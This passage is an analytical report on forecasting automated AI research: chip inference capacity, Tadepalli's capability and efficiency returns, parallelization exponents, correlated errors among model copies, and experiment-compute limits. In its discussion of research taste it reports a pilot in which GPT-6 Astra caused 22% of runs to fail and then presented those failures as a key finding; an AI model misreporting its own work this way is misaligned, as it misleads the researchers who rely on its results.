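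*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explains that Epoch AI built its index of inference capacity because that capacity can improve much more than processing speed. Nexithon Technologies reports that, by the index's estimates, a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. Each chip of that generation can do about 1.9 times as much inference in a group of 72 as in a group of eight.

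The tenfold discrepancy arises because stored contexts can use only the memory left over after the model's parameters are loaded. Eight H100s have about 720 GB between them. Kimi's parameters take up 500 GB, which leaves about 27 GB per chip for contexts. In a GB300 rack, 72 chips share one set of parameters, which leaves about 280 GB per chip. A GB300 therefore has about ten times as much room for contexts as an H100, with only about three times the memory. With a somewhat larger model, the eight H100s would have no room for contexts at all.

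Tests on real chips support the same conclusion. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that each GB300 could support 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, while each H200 could support 1.4. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory and the same processing speed. Artificial Analysis, which ran the benchmark, measures how many agents a system can serve while meeting a minimum speed and a maximum wait. The 41-fold gap is probably too large, because Artificial Analysis configured the H200 without a vendor's help and thinks that setup may have more room for improvement.

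Li derived the 4.6-fold growth in the world's capacity to run agents by combining the index with data on chip sales. Since 8-bit processing speed grew only 2.6-fold, inference capacity per unit of processing speed rose by a factor of almost 1.8. In the formula N = e × share × K, this raises e without any improvement in the AI researchers themselves, so a forecaster who assumes that hardware adds to N only through K would miss it.

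This is a change from Epoch AI's view six months earlier. In May it estimated that memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and processing speed 3.4-fold, and concluded that 3.4-fold was a good approximation for inference capacity, even with long contexts. But that calculation covered only Nvidia's Blackwell chips, all in 72-chip racks. It left out the gain from replacing older eight-chip systems, which is probably a large part of what the index measured. The index is the better guide to a mixed stock, though it too relies on a model of chip performance rather than tests of every system.

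### When H100-equivalents mislead

Training resembles reading in that thousands of tokens pass through the same parameters together, so arithmetic is usually the main constraint. H100-equivalents are therefore a reasonable measure of how many training runs a lab can do, including most small experimental ones. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception because the model has to write many attempts at each task. H100-equivalents are a worse measure of how many AI researchers the lab can run.

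Suppose one developer has a million H100s and another has 400,000 GB300s. Both have a million H100-equivalents and could do similar amounts of training, but by Epoch AI's index, the second could run ten times as many copies of the same model. If both had the same mix of chips, grouped in the same way, any error from using H100-equivalents to estimate copies would be the same factor for each, and the ratio of their H100-equivalents would be a good guide to the ratio of their copies.

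Leading developers use different mixes of chips. According to Peake, Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, and OpenAI uses Cerebras for some of its inference. Epoch AI's central estimates for the compute stocks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at the end of 2025 differ by a factor of less than 1.5, so differences in memory and links could easily change their order.

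H100-equivalents are a poor measure of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, announced in April 2025. The system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips closely enough that they can work on one model together. Each chip has roughly a third of the processing speed of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so the system equals about 300 H100s. That many H100s would typically come as about 38 separate eight-chip servers. Each server would need its own set of the model's parameters, and a very large model might not fit on any of them. CloudMatrix can hold one set for all its chips and use the rest of its memory for stored contexts. It can also spread a model over many more chips to make each copy faster, if the links between them are fast enough.

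The same number doesn't reflect CloudMatrix's weaknesses. Its chips use an older manufacturing process, so it needs more electricity than Nvidia's newer racks for the same amount of arithmetic, and it costs more. A developer short of power might run fewer copies on it despite the better links. Its reliability in large installations was also unclear when Huawei announced it.

Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, makes it even harder to use a single rate for converting compute into a number of copies. Epoch AI notes that the chip comes in two variants, and that Huawei optimized one of them, the 950PR, for reading input. The 950PR does 2 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations a second and has 128 GB of memory. A stock of only 950PRs could probably generate output for fewer copies than its processing speed suggests.

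These corrections matter most when two stocks are close in size. According to a November 2026 estimate on Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest data center. If better links let Huawei run twice as many copies per H100-equivalent, Horinger could still run only about a seventh as many copies as Colossus 2.

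## Are fewer, smarter copies worth more than many weaker ones?

A lab that has set aside chips for automated researchers must choose which model to run on them. If computation is the only limit, the same chips could run one copy of a model with 500 billion active parameters, ten copies of a model with 50 billion, or one copy of the smaller model that writes ten times as many tokens of reasoning before it answers.

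A headcount treats these options as interchangeable, because N counts only the total amount of work. This is reasonable if the small model can do everything the large one can, given more tokens or more attempts. It fails when some tasks are beyond the small model. Suppose the small model writes routine code with a tenth of the large model's compute but cannot work out why a big training run has become unstable. If the lab chose the small model, a headcount based on coding would be ten times as high, even though none of those researchers could diagnose the training run.

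### First-year students and a leading researcher

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that the standard economic model of research is wrong to measure research effort as a single quantity, because enough unproductive researchers then always add up to a productive one. For example, the model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

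His own model divides AI research into many tasks and gives AI two separate properties. *Capability* is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and people have to do the rest. *Efficiency* is the amount of research work that one unit of compute yields on the tasks AI can do, so it is the e of the headcount formula restricted to those tasks.

Research needs all of the tasks, and the *task elasticity* measures how easily extra work on some of them makes up for too little work on others. At 0, the task with the least work limits the whole project. At 1 or above, enough work on some tasks can make up for a shortage in the others. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy. The formulas below write the task elasticity as τ instead of Tadepalli's σ, because forecasters often use σ for how easily research labor can replace experiment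 compute.

The model's compute is inference compute only. Training runs and experiments don't appear in it.

Suppose a lab has L human researchers and N researcher-equivalents of AI labor, and its AI can do a share *a* of the tasks. If the AI workforce is large compared with the human one, people do only the tasks that AI can't, and research output is

**R = [a^(1/τ) × N^(−(1−τ)/τ) + (1−a)^(1/τ) × L^(−(1−τ)/τ)]^(−τ/(1−τ))**

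If the AI workforce is small enough that *a* exceeds N ÷ (L + N), people also help with the tasks AI can do, and output is simply L + N. Two limits follow from this:

- **R ≤ L + N.** Output can't exceed the total workforce.
- **R ≤ L ÷ (1 − a)^(1/(1−τ)).** Output can't exceed what the lab could achieve with an unlimited number of AI researchers, because its human staff would still have to do the remaining tasks.

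The table applies the formula to a lab with 1,000 human researchers. Output is measured in human researchers, so the lab's output without AI would be 1,000.

| AI researcher-equivalents | Output if AI can do half the tasks | Output if AI can do 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,300 | 11,000 |
| 100,000 | 5,500 | 68,000 |
| Unlimited | 5,900 | 370,000 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 AI researchers raises output by less than a third with the less capable AI, but sixfold with the more capable one. When the lab has only 1,000 AI researchers, greater capability adds nothing, because there are too few of them to do even half the tasks better than people would.

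How much extra compute a better model is worth therefore depends on how many chips a lab has. If the lab could run 100,000 researcher-equivalents of the weaker model, it would get the same output from about 4,500 of the stronger one, so the stronger model would be the better choice even if it needed 20 times as much compute for the same work. With only enough chips for 10,000 of the weaker model, the stronger one would be worth about three times the compute, and with chips for 1,000, it would be worth no extra compute.

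These results are sensitive to τ. When AI can do half the tasks, unlimited AI researchers would raise the lab's output to 2,000 if τ were 0, and to 59,000 if it were 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range. Economists have usually based such values on how machines replace labor across whole economies, which may be a poor guide to AI labs. A lab could also reorganize its research around what its AI does well, which would make tasks easier to substitute.

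### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli uses the model to ask when a software intelligence explosion could occur with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. The level of AI technology, A, grows at the rate

**growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β**

Here δ is a constant, λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. Each 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

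- **Efficiency returns: λη ÷ β > 1**
- **Capability returns: λμ ÷ ((1 − τ)β) > 1**

The efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability returns are the same measure for the output in the table's bottom row. AI now has to pass the returns test from Eth and Davidson's toy model for both efficiency and capability.

In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates. If only efficiency improves quickly, the lab gets an enormous AI workforce, but its progress is limited by the tasks people must still do, which economists call a Baumol effect. If only capability improves quickly, the lab spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they are the only way to get more AI researchers from a fixed stock of chips.

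AI never does every task in this model, though the share left to people can shrink toward zero. Tadepalli's analysis therefore applies to the period leading up to full automation, while Eth and Davidson's starts from full automation.

### What recent progress implies

To estimate the returns, Tadepalli divides how fast AI has improved by how fast research effort has grown. He measures research effort by the number of staff at frontier labs, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT's release.

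For efficiency, he combines four estimates of how quickly the computation needed for a fixed level of performance is falling. The most relevant uses the prices of openly available models that reach the same score on graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it implies efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year. The lowest estimate implies only about 9% a year, because it counts only improvements that help models of every size. The combined estimate is about 2.5-fold a year, barely faster than the growth in staff, so efficiency returns are 1.07.

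Tadepalli measures capability by METR's *time horizon*. This is how long a task can take a skilled person if a model is to complete it half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the time horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more compute, which a software intelligence explosion can't rely on. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

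He then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges that he chose to span the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it had lower returns than capability in 80% of simulations. But the central estimate for capability may be too high. Capability returns were only 2.01 in the median simulation, because the ranges for two inputs extend much further below his central values than above them.

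The efficiency estimate is also fragile. The returns would be about 1.6 if efficiency doubled every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimate, but about 0.1 at the lowest of the four rates. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together would.

The capability estimate has a different weakness: whether AI can do a task depends on the task's length. An experienced researcher may need only ten minutes to decide that a project isn't worth continuing. In the model, AI has already automated that decision, along with every other ten-minute task. If the hardest parts of research are short judgments, a longer time horizon won't automate them at the rate Tadepalli assumes, and capability could be the bottleneck after all.

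Rating the tasks one by one would avoid this problem. Epoch AI has made a first attempt, rating more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates each. Repeating the ratings over time would show how quickly the share of automated tasks is rising.

### When many weaker copies are better

Weaker copies are most useful when a lab can easily check their work. If a researcher wants a program to run faster, a computer can test thousands of candidate versions, and it doesn't matter how many fail. Suppose a large model solves a problem in 30% of attempts, while a small one uses a tenth as much compute per attempt and succeeds in 5%. Ten attempts by the small model use as much compute as one by the large model and, if they are independent, have a 40% chance of producing at least one solution.

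The calculation changes if the small model's failures cluster on certain problems. Suppose it solves a tenth of all problems half the time and the rest never. Its average success rate is still 5%, but ten attempts at each problem would solve just under 10% of them, and a thousand attempts would solve no more than 10%. A lab can't tell from the average success rate whether the failures cluster.

Prices also favor weaker models for much routine work. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 earned the top score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, averaging $26.54 and 45 minutes per task. It wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median competing model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already don't justify the cost of Fable 5.2. Epoch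 AI's upper bound of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist assumes they run on cheap models, as Stewart notes in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

A lab can also train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, which is called *distillation*. The small model gains some of the large one's ability and takes less compute to run. In Tadepalli's terms, this raises efficiency on tasks the large model could already do. The lab could then keep the large model for the hardest decisions and give everything else to distilled copies. O'Shei recommends a similar arrangement for companies that build agents, in which the expensive model takes over only when cheaper ones get stuck. This arrangement depends on detecting when a model is stuck, which is easy when a program crashes but harder when an agent is confidently pursuing a bad idea.

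### Research taste

*Research taste* is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Extra copies are a poor substitute for it because every bad choice uses up experiment compute. Suppose a lab has enough compute for 100 experiments a month. It finds 20 improvements if one in five of its researchers' ideas works, but only five if one in twenty does. Adding more of the weaker researchers would produce more ideas to test, but the lab could still run only 100 experiments.

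Tadepalli's model, which doesn't include experiments, omits this benefit. The model also treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task, so if AI can choose research directions at all, choosing them better counts as doing more of the same work. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman taste, which is prominent in forecasts by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027.

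Epoch AI tested something close to research taste by giving models the work its staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

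They also preferred their own work to better work by people. That is a serious problem for a lab that hopes to replace one good researcher with a hundred mediocre ones. A hundred proposals may well include an excellent one, but somebody has to recognize it, and copies with poor judgment can't be relied on to do so.

The 17-point gap is informative because the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. A forecaster who used the index to estimate e would rate their copies as equally good. Some of the gap may come from Fable thinking longer rather than from better judgment in each step, in which case a lab would have to use more tokens to get that part of the improvement.

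An earlier round of the test shows how poor judgment can waste compute. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A lab with thousands of such copies would waste compute on the failed runs and then on the research that built on them.

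Epoch AI's work is a small and unusual sample. The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, and some of them involved graphic design or writing short articles. Epoch AI studies AI rather than building it, so its tasks also differ from the work of improving a frontier model.

Two tests closer to AI research had similar results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of the technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time on experiments.

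The other test, by Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton, gave an AI system the research questions behind two new machine-learning papers and asked the papers' authors to grade its work. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, describes the results. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing credits for each paper. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on technical errors, but it settled on a hypothesis too early and seldom went back when a method failed. The authors gave it 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. It left much of its time and computing budget unused, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. Some experts blamed the software around the model and thought tighter controls would fix part of the problem. The system ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken.

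Some evidence suggests that AI's research taste is improving quickly. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites an analysis which found that AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. In Hall and Myers's own test, the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. The two findings are compatible if designing a good experiment is easier for AI than deciding what to study. Copies with that mix of skills would waste less compute on badly designed experiments, but a lab would still need people, or a better model, to choose their research questions.

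### A follower with more chips and a weaker model

A follower with a large chip stock can run more copies than the leader, and Tadepalli's formula gives a rough idea of how much that would help. Mantell and Stewart report that the best openly available model scores about the same on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models of six to seven months ago. METR's time horizon doubles about one and a half times in that period. If a follower were that far behind in AI research as well, then by Tadepalli's estimates it would have to leave nearly four times as much of the work to people than the leader would. If the leader's AI could do 90% of research tasks, the follower's could do about 61%.

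If each developer has 1,000 human researchers and the leader also has 10,000 AI researcher-equivalents, the leader's output would be about 11,000. The follower's output would be about 6,100 with the same number of AI researchers and 9,500 with ten times as many. Even with unlimited chips, the follower would only match the leader.

The result reverses if AI researchers are scarce. If the leader could run only 1,000 researcher-equivalents, its output would be 2,000, and a follower with 10,000 would produce three times as much despite its weaker model. Leading developers are probably closer to the first case, where AI researchers are plentiful, since a tenth of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run 86,000 researcher-equivalents even if each used 80 million tokens per workday. If hard research tasks take far more tokens than that, the follower's extra chips would be worth more.

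Training a stronger model would also be a better use of the follower's surplus chips than running weak copies, since more than half of the growth in METR's time horizon came from increased compute, according to the estimate Tadepalli uses. If both developers' models eventually learned to do every research task, human staff would no longer limit the research. A tenfold advantage in AI researchers would then provide nearly ten times the research effort, although identical copies working in parallel would still duplicate some of each other's work.

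## How much faster does research go with ten times as many copies?

A factory can at least double its output by doubling its workers, machines and materials, but doubling a lab's research staff may not double its progress, because a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds nothing. Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, starts from this contrast. A larger staff speeds up research only to the extent that the lab can divide the work into different useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results.

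Researchers often have the same ideas. If 100 researchers each picked one of 100 equally promising ideas at random, they would try only about 63 of them. A manager could assign the ideas instead, but coordination takes time. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and 100 people form 4,950.

Some steps also have to wait for others, as when the result of one experiment determines what the next should be. Suppose such steps make up a fifth of a project and the rest can be split evenly among any number of researchers. Ten researchers would finish the project 3.6 times as fast as one, a hundred would finish it 4.8 times as fast, and no number could finish it more than five times as fast.

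### The parallelization exponent

Forecasters usually combine these losses into one number, the *parallelization exponent* λ, which also appears in Tadepalli's growth formula. Research speed is proportional to research input raised to the power λ, so ten times the input gives 10^λ times the speed.

| λ | Speed with 10 times the input | Speed with 1,000 times the input | Input needed for 10 times the speed |
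|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 126 | 27 times |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 16 | 316 times |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 4 | 100,000 times |

These figures assume that the lab's experiments grow along with its copies, and the gain is smaller if they don't. If one developer had three times as many chips as its rival and used them in the same proportions, it would do research three times as fast at λ = 1, about 1.9 times as fast at 0.6 and 1.25 times as fast at 0.2.

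Published values of λ cover most of that range. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined economists' estimates for research in general and found an average of around 0.2. Estimates tended to be higher when economists measured research input by labor, the closest match to counting copies. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias.

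People who forecast AI progress mostly assume higher values. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.6 but say they know of no good evidence about the true value. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses about 0.5 for coding work, whether people or AI do it. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, assume roughly 0.7 when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 staff, but 0.3 from 4,000 to 200,000.

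A falling exponent makes sense if some steps have to wait for others. In the project where a fifth of the work must happen in sequence, the first tenfold increase in staff gives a λ of 0.55, and the second gives only 0.13. An exponent that fits a lab with thousands of researchers could therefore be much too high for one with millions.

All of this evidence comes from people, and it isn't clear whether λ would be higher or lower for copies. A company that hires ten times as many researchers usually has to accept less able ones and train them all, which lowers its λ in ways that wouldn't affect copies. On the other hand, people differ from one another more than copies do. Even with the lowest of these exponents, a thousand times the input would still make research four times as fast. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of AI researchers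 would have a negligible impact.

A low λ doesn't rule out a software intelligence explosion either. Whether progress accelerates depends largely on how λ compares with β, the rate at which new ideas get harder to find, and we can estimate their ratio from past data better than we can estimate either one. If λ is low, researchers made their past progress despite wasting much of their effort, which implies that ideas were getting harder to find more slowly than we would otherwise think. Davidson and Houlden therefore estimate the returns to research directly from past progress, and in their model λ mainly affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. This reasoning works only if λ stays the same as the workforce grows.

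### A ceiling on useful researchers

If λ is constant, enough input can make research arbitrarily fast. Even with λ at 0.2, a lab with 10³⁰ times the input could do research a million times faster. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An AI lab couldn't avoid such steps by trying everything at once, because a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. A device that stored them all would be too large for light to cross within the age of the universe.

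Trammell therefore adds *parallelization technology* to the standard model. This is whatever helps researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could use it to test many changes in parallel. So would Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project. At any given time, this technology can make use of only so much research effort:

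**effective research input = the smaller of (effort available, effort that current technology can use)**

Trammell thinks the effort available has usually been the scarcer of the two. If so, historical data contain little information about the ceiling. Automation could increase effort so quickly that the ceiling becomes the main limit, and the outcome would then depend on how fast the ceiling rises.

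Eth and Davidson's toy model can illustrate Trammell's three cases. In the version that accelerates, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last and gives the lab twice as many researchers. If the lab starts at the ceiling, it can use more researchers only as the ceiling rises.

| Constraint | Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of efficiency | Length of the first three doublings | Result |
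|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 times or more | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months | Explosion, as in the standard model |
| Soft | 1.7 times | 2, 1.8 and 1.6 months | Slower explosion |
| Hard | 1.5 times | 2, 2 and 2 months | Steady exponential growth |

The soft constraint delays infinite progress from eight months to 17 months, and the hard constraint prevents it. Under the hard constraint, automation can still raise the rate of progress, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

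Eth and Davidson present evidence that AI software has improved faster than research effort has grown. In Trammell's model, this faster improvement is still necessary for a technological explosion but no longer sufficient. He still thinks automating research will probably produce one, and his main complaint is that forecasts of its timing leave out an important number.

Researchers have barely studied how much faster research would go with ten times as many copies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Returns can diminish because working in parallel is inefficient or because improvements get harder to find, and comparing groups over a fixed period separates these two causes. At some size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work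 or get in each other's way.

One round of this experiment would measure only the current ceiling. To tell the three cases apart, researchers would have to repeat it with better models and coordination tools, then compare growth in the number of agents a lab can use with growth in the number it can run. They could also study past improvements to NanoGPT's training. Many researchers could have found these simultaneously if most of them work independently of one another, but a larger staff would have helped less if each depends on earlier ones. Either way, NanoGPT probably makes research look easier to divide than it is at the frontier, because small training runs finish quickly and large ones can take months.

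### Ten copies or one copy ten times as fast

A copy that works ten times as fast can do everything that ten ordinary copies can, by switching between their tasks. But ten ordinary copies can't finish a chain of dependent steps any sooner than one can. The fast copy also doesn't have to coordinate with others, and it starts each idea knowing how the last one turned out.

Suppose a project has ten rounds, each with four days of thinking followed by a one-day experiment, and the thinking can't be split among copies. At ordinary speed, the project takes 50 days no matter how many copies the lab has. A copy that thinks ten times as fast finishes in 14 days, because the thinking takes four days but the experiments still take ten. Faster thinking therefore avoids much of the parallelization penalty.

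Many problems within machine learning may have a similar structure. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that progress in reasoning, making decisions and modeling systems that change over time requires more sequential computation, not just more parallel computation. As evidence, it cites the finding that models give better answers when they reason step by step. We can't infer from the hypothesis how much of AI research consists of such problems.

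Davidson and Houlden consider replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In their model, the extra copies make software progress 2.8 times as fast and the extra speed makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined gain of about 15 times. Both effects are modest because the model holds experiment compute fixed and gives research labor only half the weight. On the same assumptions, ten times as many copies would make progress 2.0 times as fast, and thinking ten times as fast would make it 3.2 times as fast. If labor had all the weight, these gains would be 4 times and 10 times.

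Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three AI companies that use the same total computation. The first has 4,000 staff and a year to work. The second has 800 staff, none better than the median researcher, and only a week. The third has 200,000 of the world's best researchers and 50 years, which represents a lab whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that progress at the second company would be at least ten times slower than at the first. He argues that anyone who agrees should expect a large speedup at the third, and his best guess is about 20 times.

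Greenblatt and Lifland's exponent for growth on that scale makes 50 times as many researchers worth only 3.2 times as much labor, so most of the third company's labor advantage comes from having more time. The comparison may exaggerate the speedup, because people need time to get started on a project, which makes a week especially short for them. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge this but point out that 50 years might also be more than 50 times as useful as one year.

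However, increasing the copies' speed by a given factor takes more hardware than increasing their number by the same factor. In Dean's forecast for AI 2027, running copies 30 times faster means running 440 times fewer of them, a trade-off that would make research faster only if λ were below about 0.56.

### New colleagues or repeated attempts?

*Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson and a co-author, assumes by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective compute, which counts better software as well as more chips. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that doubling a model's thinking time doesn't make its answers twice as good. According to OpenAI's results, steady gains in accuracy take exponentially more compute. The reader also thought running a second AI system was very different from hiring a second researcher, who would bring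 new ideas and a different background.

Davidson's co-author replied that a lab would have many tasks for its copies, so it wouldn't use them to make repeated attempts at one. He asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a top lab. The duplicates would start with the same ideas and training, but they could learn new fields, as engineers often do. If the lab hired people instead, each new researcher would tend to be less able than the last, because the pool of talent is limited.

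The reader accepted that a few copies of Ava might increase output almost in proportion. But in a large company staffed only by Avas, everyone would have the same blind spots, and the reader thought science depends on disagreement between people who think differently.

The two were partly discussing different steps in the argument. Davidson's co-author could be right that doubling compute doubles the number of researchers (N), while λ determines how much those researchers speed up research. The Ava example is a good reason to think copies would be better than the same number of additional hires. It doesn't show that a thousand copies would do a thousand times as much as one, because even a thousand excellent researchers with different backgrounds wouldn't. The reader's objection is strongest when many copies work on the same question, such as which research direction a lab should choose.

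### Shared knowledge and shared mistakes

The similarity between copies is a concern, but it also makes them easier to coordinate. New copies can start with the same model and working context, then exchange code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to cause a large, one-time increase in the number of researchers a lab can use. Copies also presumably won't leave and use what they know to start a competitor, as human researchers sometimes do. Davidson and Houlden add that AI systems might eventually share their internal states directly, which could be much faster and more precise than language.

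Copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that labs have already solved this problem, so their estimate of a twentyfold speedup doesn't include any loss from it.

A standard formula from statistics shows how large the loss could be. Suppose n copies each estimate how well a research idea will work, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

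**n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

independent estimates. If ρ is 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent opinions and a million copies are worth five. The loss is much smaller when copies work on separate tasks or when a computer can check the results, because the lab then doesn't depend on their shared judgment.

Labs may be able to make copies less alike. Neural networks are much easier to change than human brains, and Trammell expects additional training to eventually make teams of AI researchers more diverse than human teams. If a lab could reduce the correlation from 0.2 to 0.05, a large group of copies would be worth up to 20 independent opinions instead of five, a gain it couldn't get by adding chips to run more of the same copies.

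## Can more AI researchers make up for too few experiments?

If better software let a lab run ten times as many researchers on the same chips, each might have only a tenth as much compute for experiments. The extra researchers could then help only by learning more from the same total compute. The speedups predicted from λ don't account for this limit.

AI research depends on trial runs because nobody can reliably predict whether a change to a model or its training will help. To test a new mix of training data, for example, a researcher trains one small model with the new mix and one without it. If the new mix gives better results, the researcher repeats the test with larger models, because the advantage often disappears as models get larger.

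### What a better researcher could save

Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to save experiment compute by removing bugs before a run starts, choosing more promising ideas, stopping runs early and testing ideas on smaller models. An invented example shows how these savings combine. Suppose a lab has enough compute for 100 full-length test runs a month. Bugs spoil 20 of them. The other 80 each test one idea, and one in five ideas works, so the lab finds 16 improvements. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

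| Change | Valid runs per month | Improvements found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 16 |
| No bugs | 100 | 20 |
| Stop failing runs a quarter of the way through | 250 | 50 |
| Halve the compute for every test | 500 | 100 |
| Choose ideas that work two times in five | 364 | 145 |

(Better ideas reduce the number of runs because more of them succeed and go to full length.)

The lab finds nine times as many improvements with the same chips, but it is running out of ways to save compute. Even if every idea worked, it would find only 200 improvements, because 200 half-size runs would use all its compute. It can't have fewer than zero bugs or a success rate above 100%, but test size has no such obvious limit. Much of the disagreement about experiments is therefore over how small a test can be and still predict a large model's results.

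### A formula for substitution

The *elasticity of substitution* σ measures how easily research labor can replace experiment compute. Forecasters usually put it into a standard economic formula. If E is experiment compute and N is the number of researcher-equivalents, both relative to their starting levels, and the two have equal weight, research output is

**R = [½ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × N^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

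When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = √(E × N). As σ approaches 0, R approaches the smaller of E and N, so adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

Suppose N rises 100-fold while E stays at 1. At σ = 0.5, both exponents inside the brackets are −1, so R = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100) = 1.98. At σ = 2, they are ½, so R = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² ≈ 30. The table also shows larger increases in N.

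| σ | N rises 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 100,000-fold | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | 266 | 25,000 | No ceiling |

Below σ = 1, output has a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)), however many researchers the lab runs. Parallelization losses come on top of this.

The formula weights compute and researchers equally for convenience, but labs spend more on compute than on staff. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If its weight in the formula were also two-thirds, a 100-fold rise in N would multiply output by only 4.6 at σ = 1, less than half the figure in the table.

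Some published models don't address the question because they leave out one of the inputs. Eth and Davidson's toy model includes researchers but not experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes, partly to simplify the mathematics, that only experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, so extra researchers would add nothing in its model.

### Ceilings borrowed from factories

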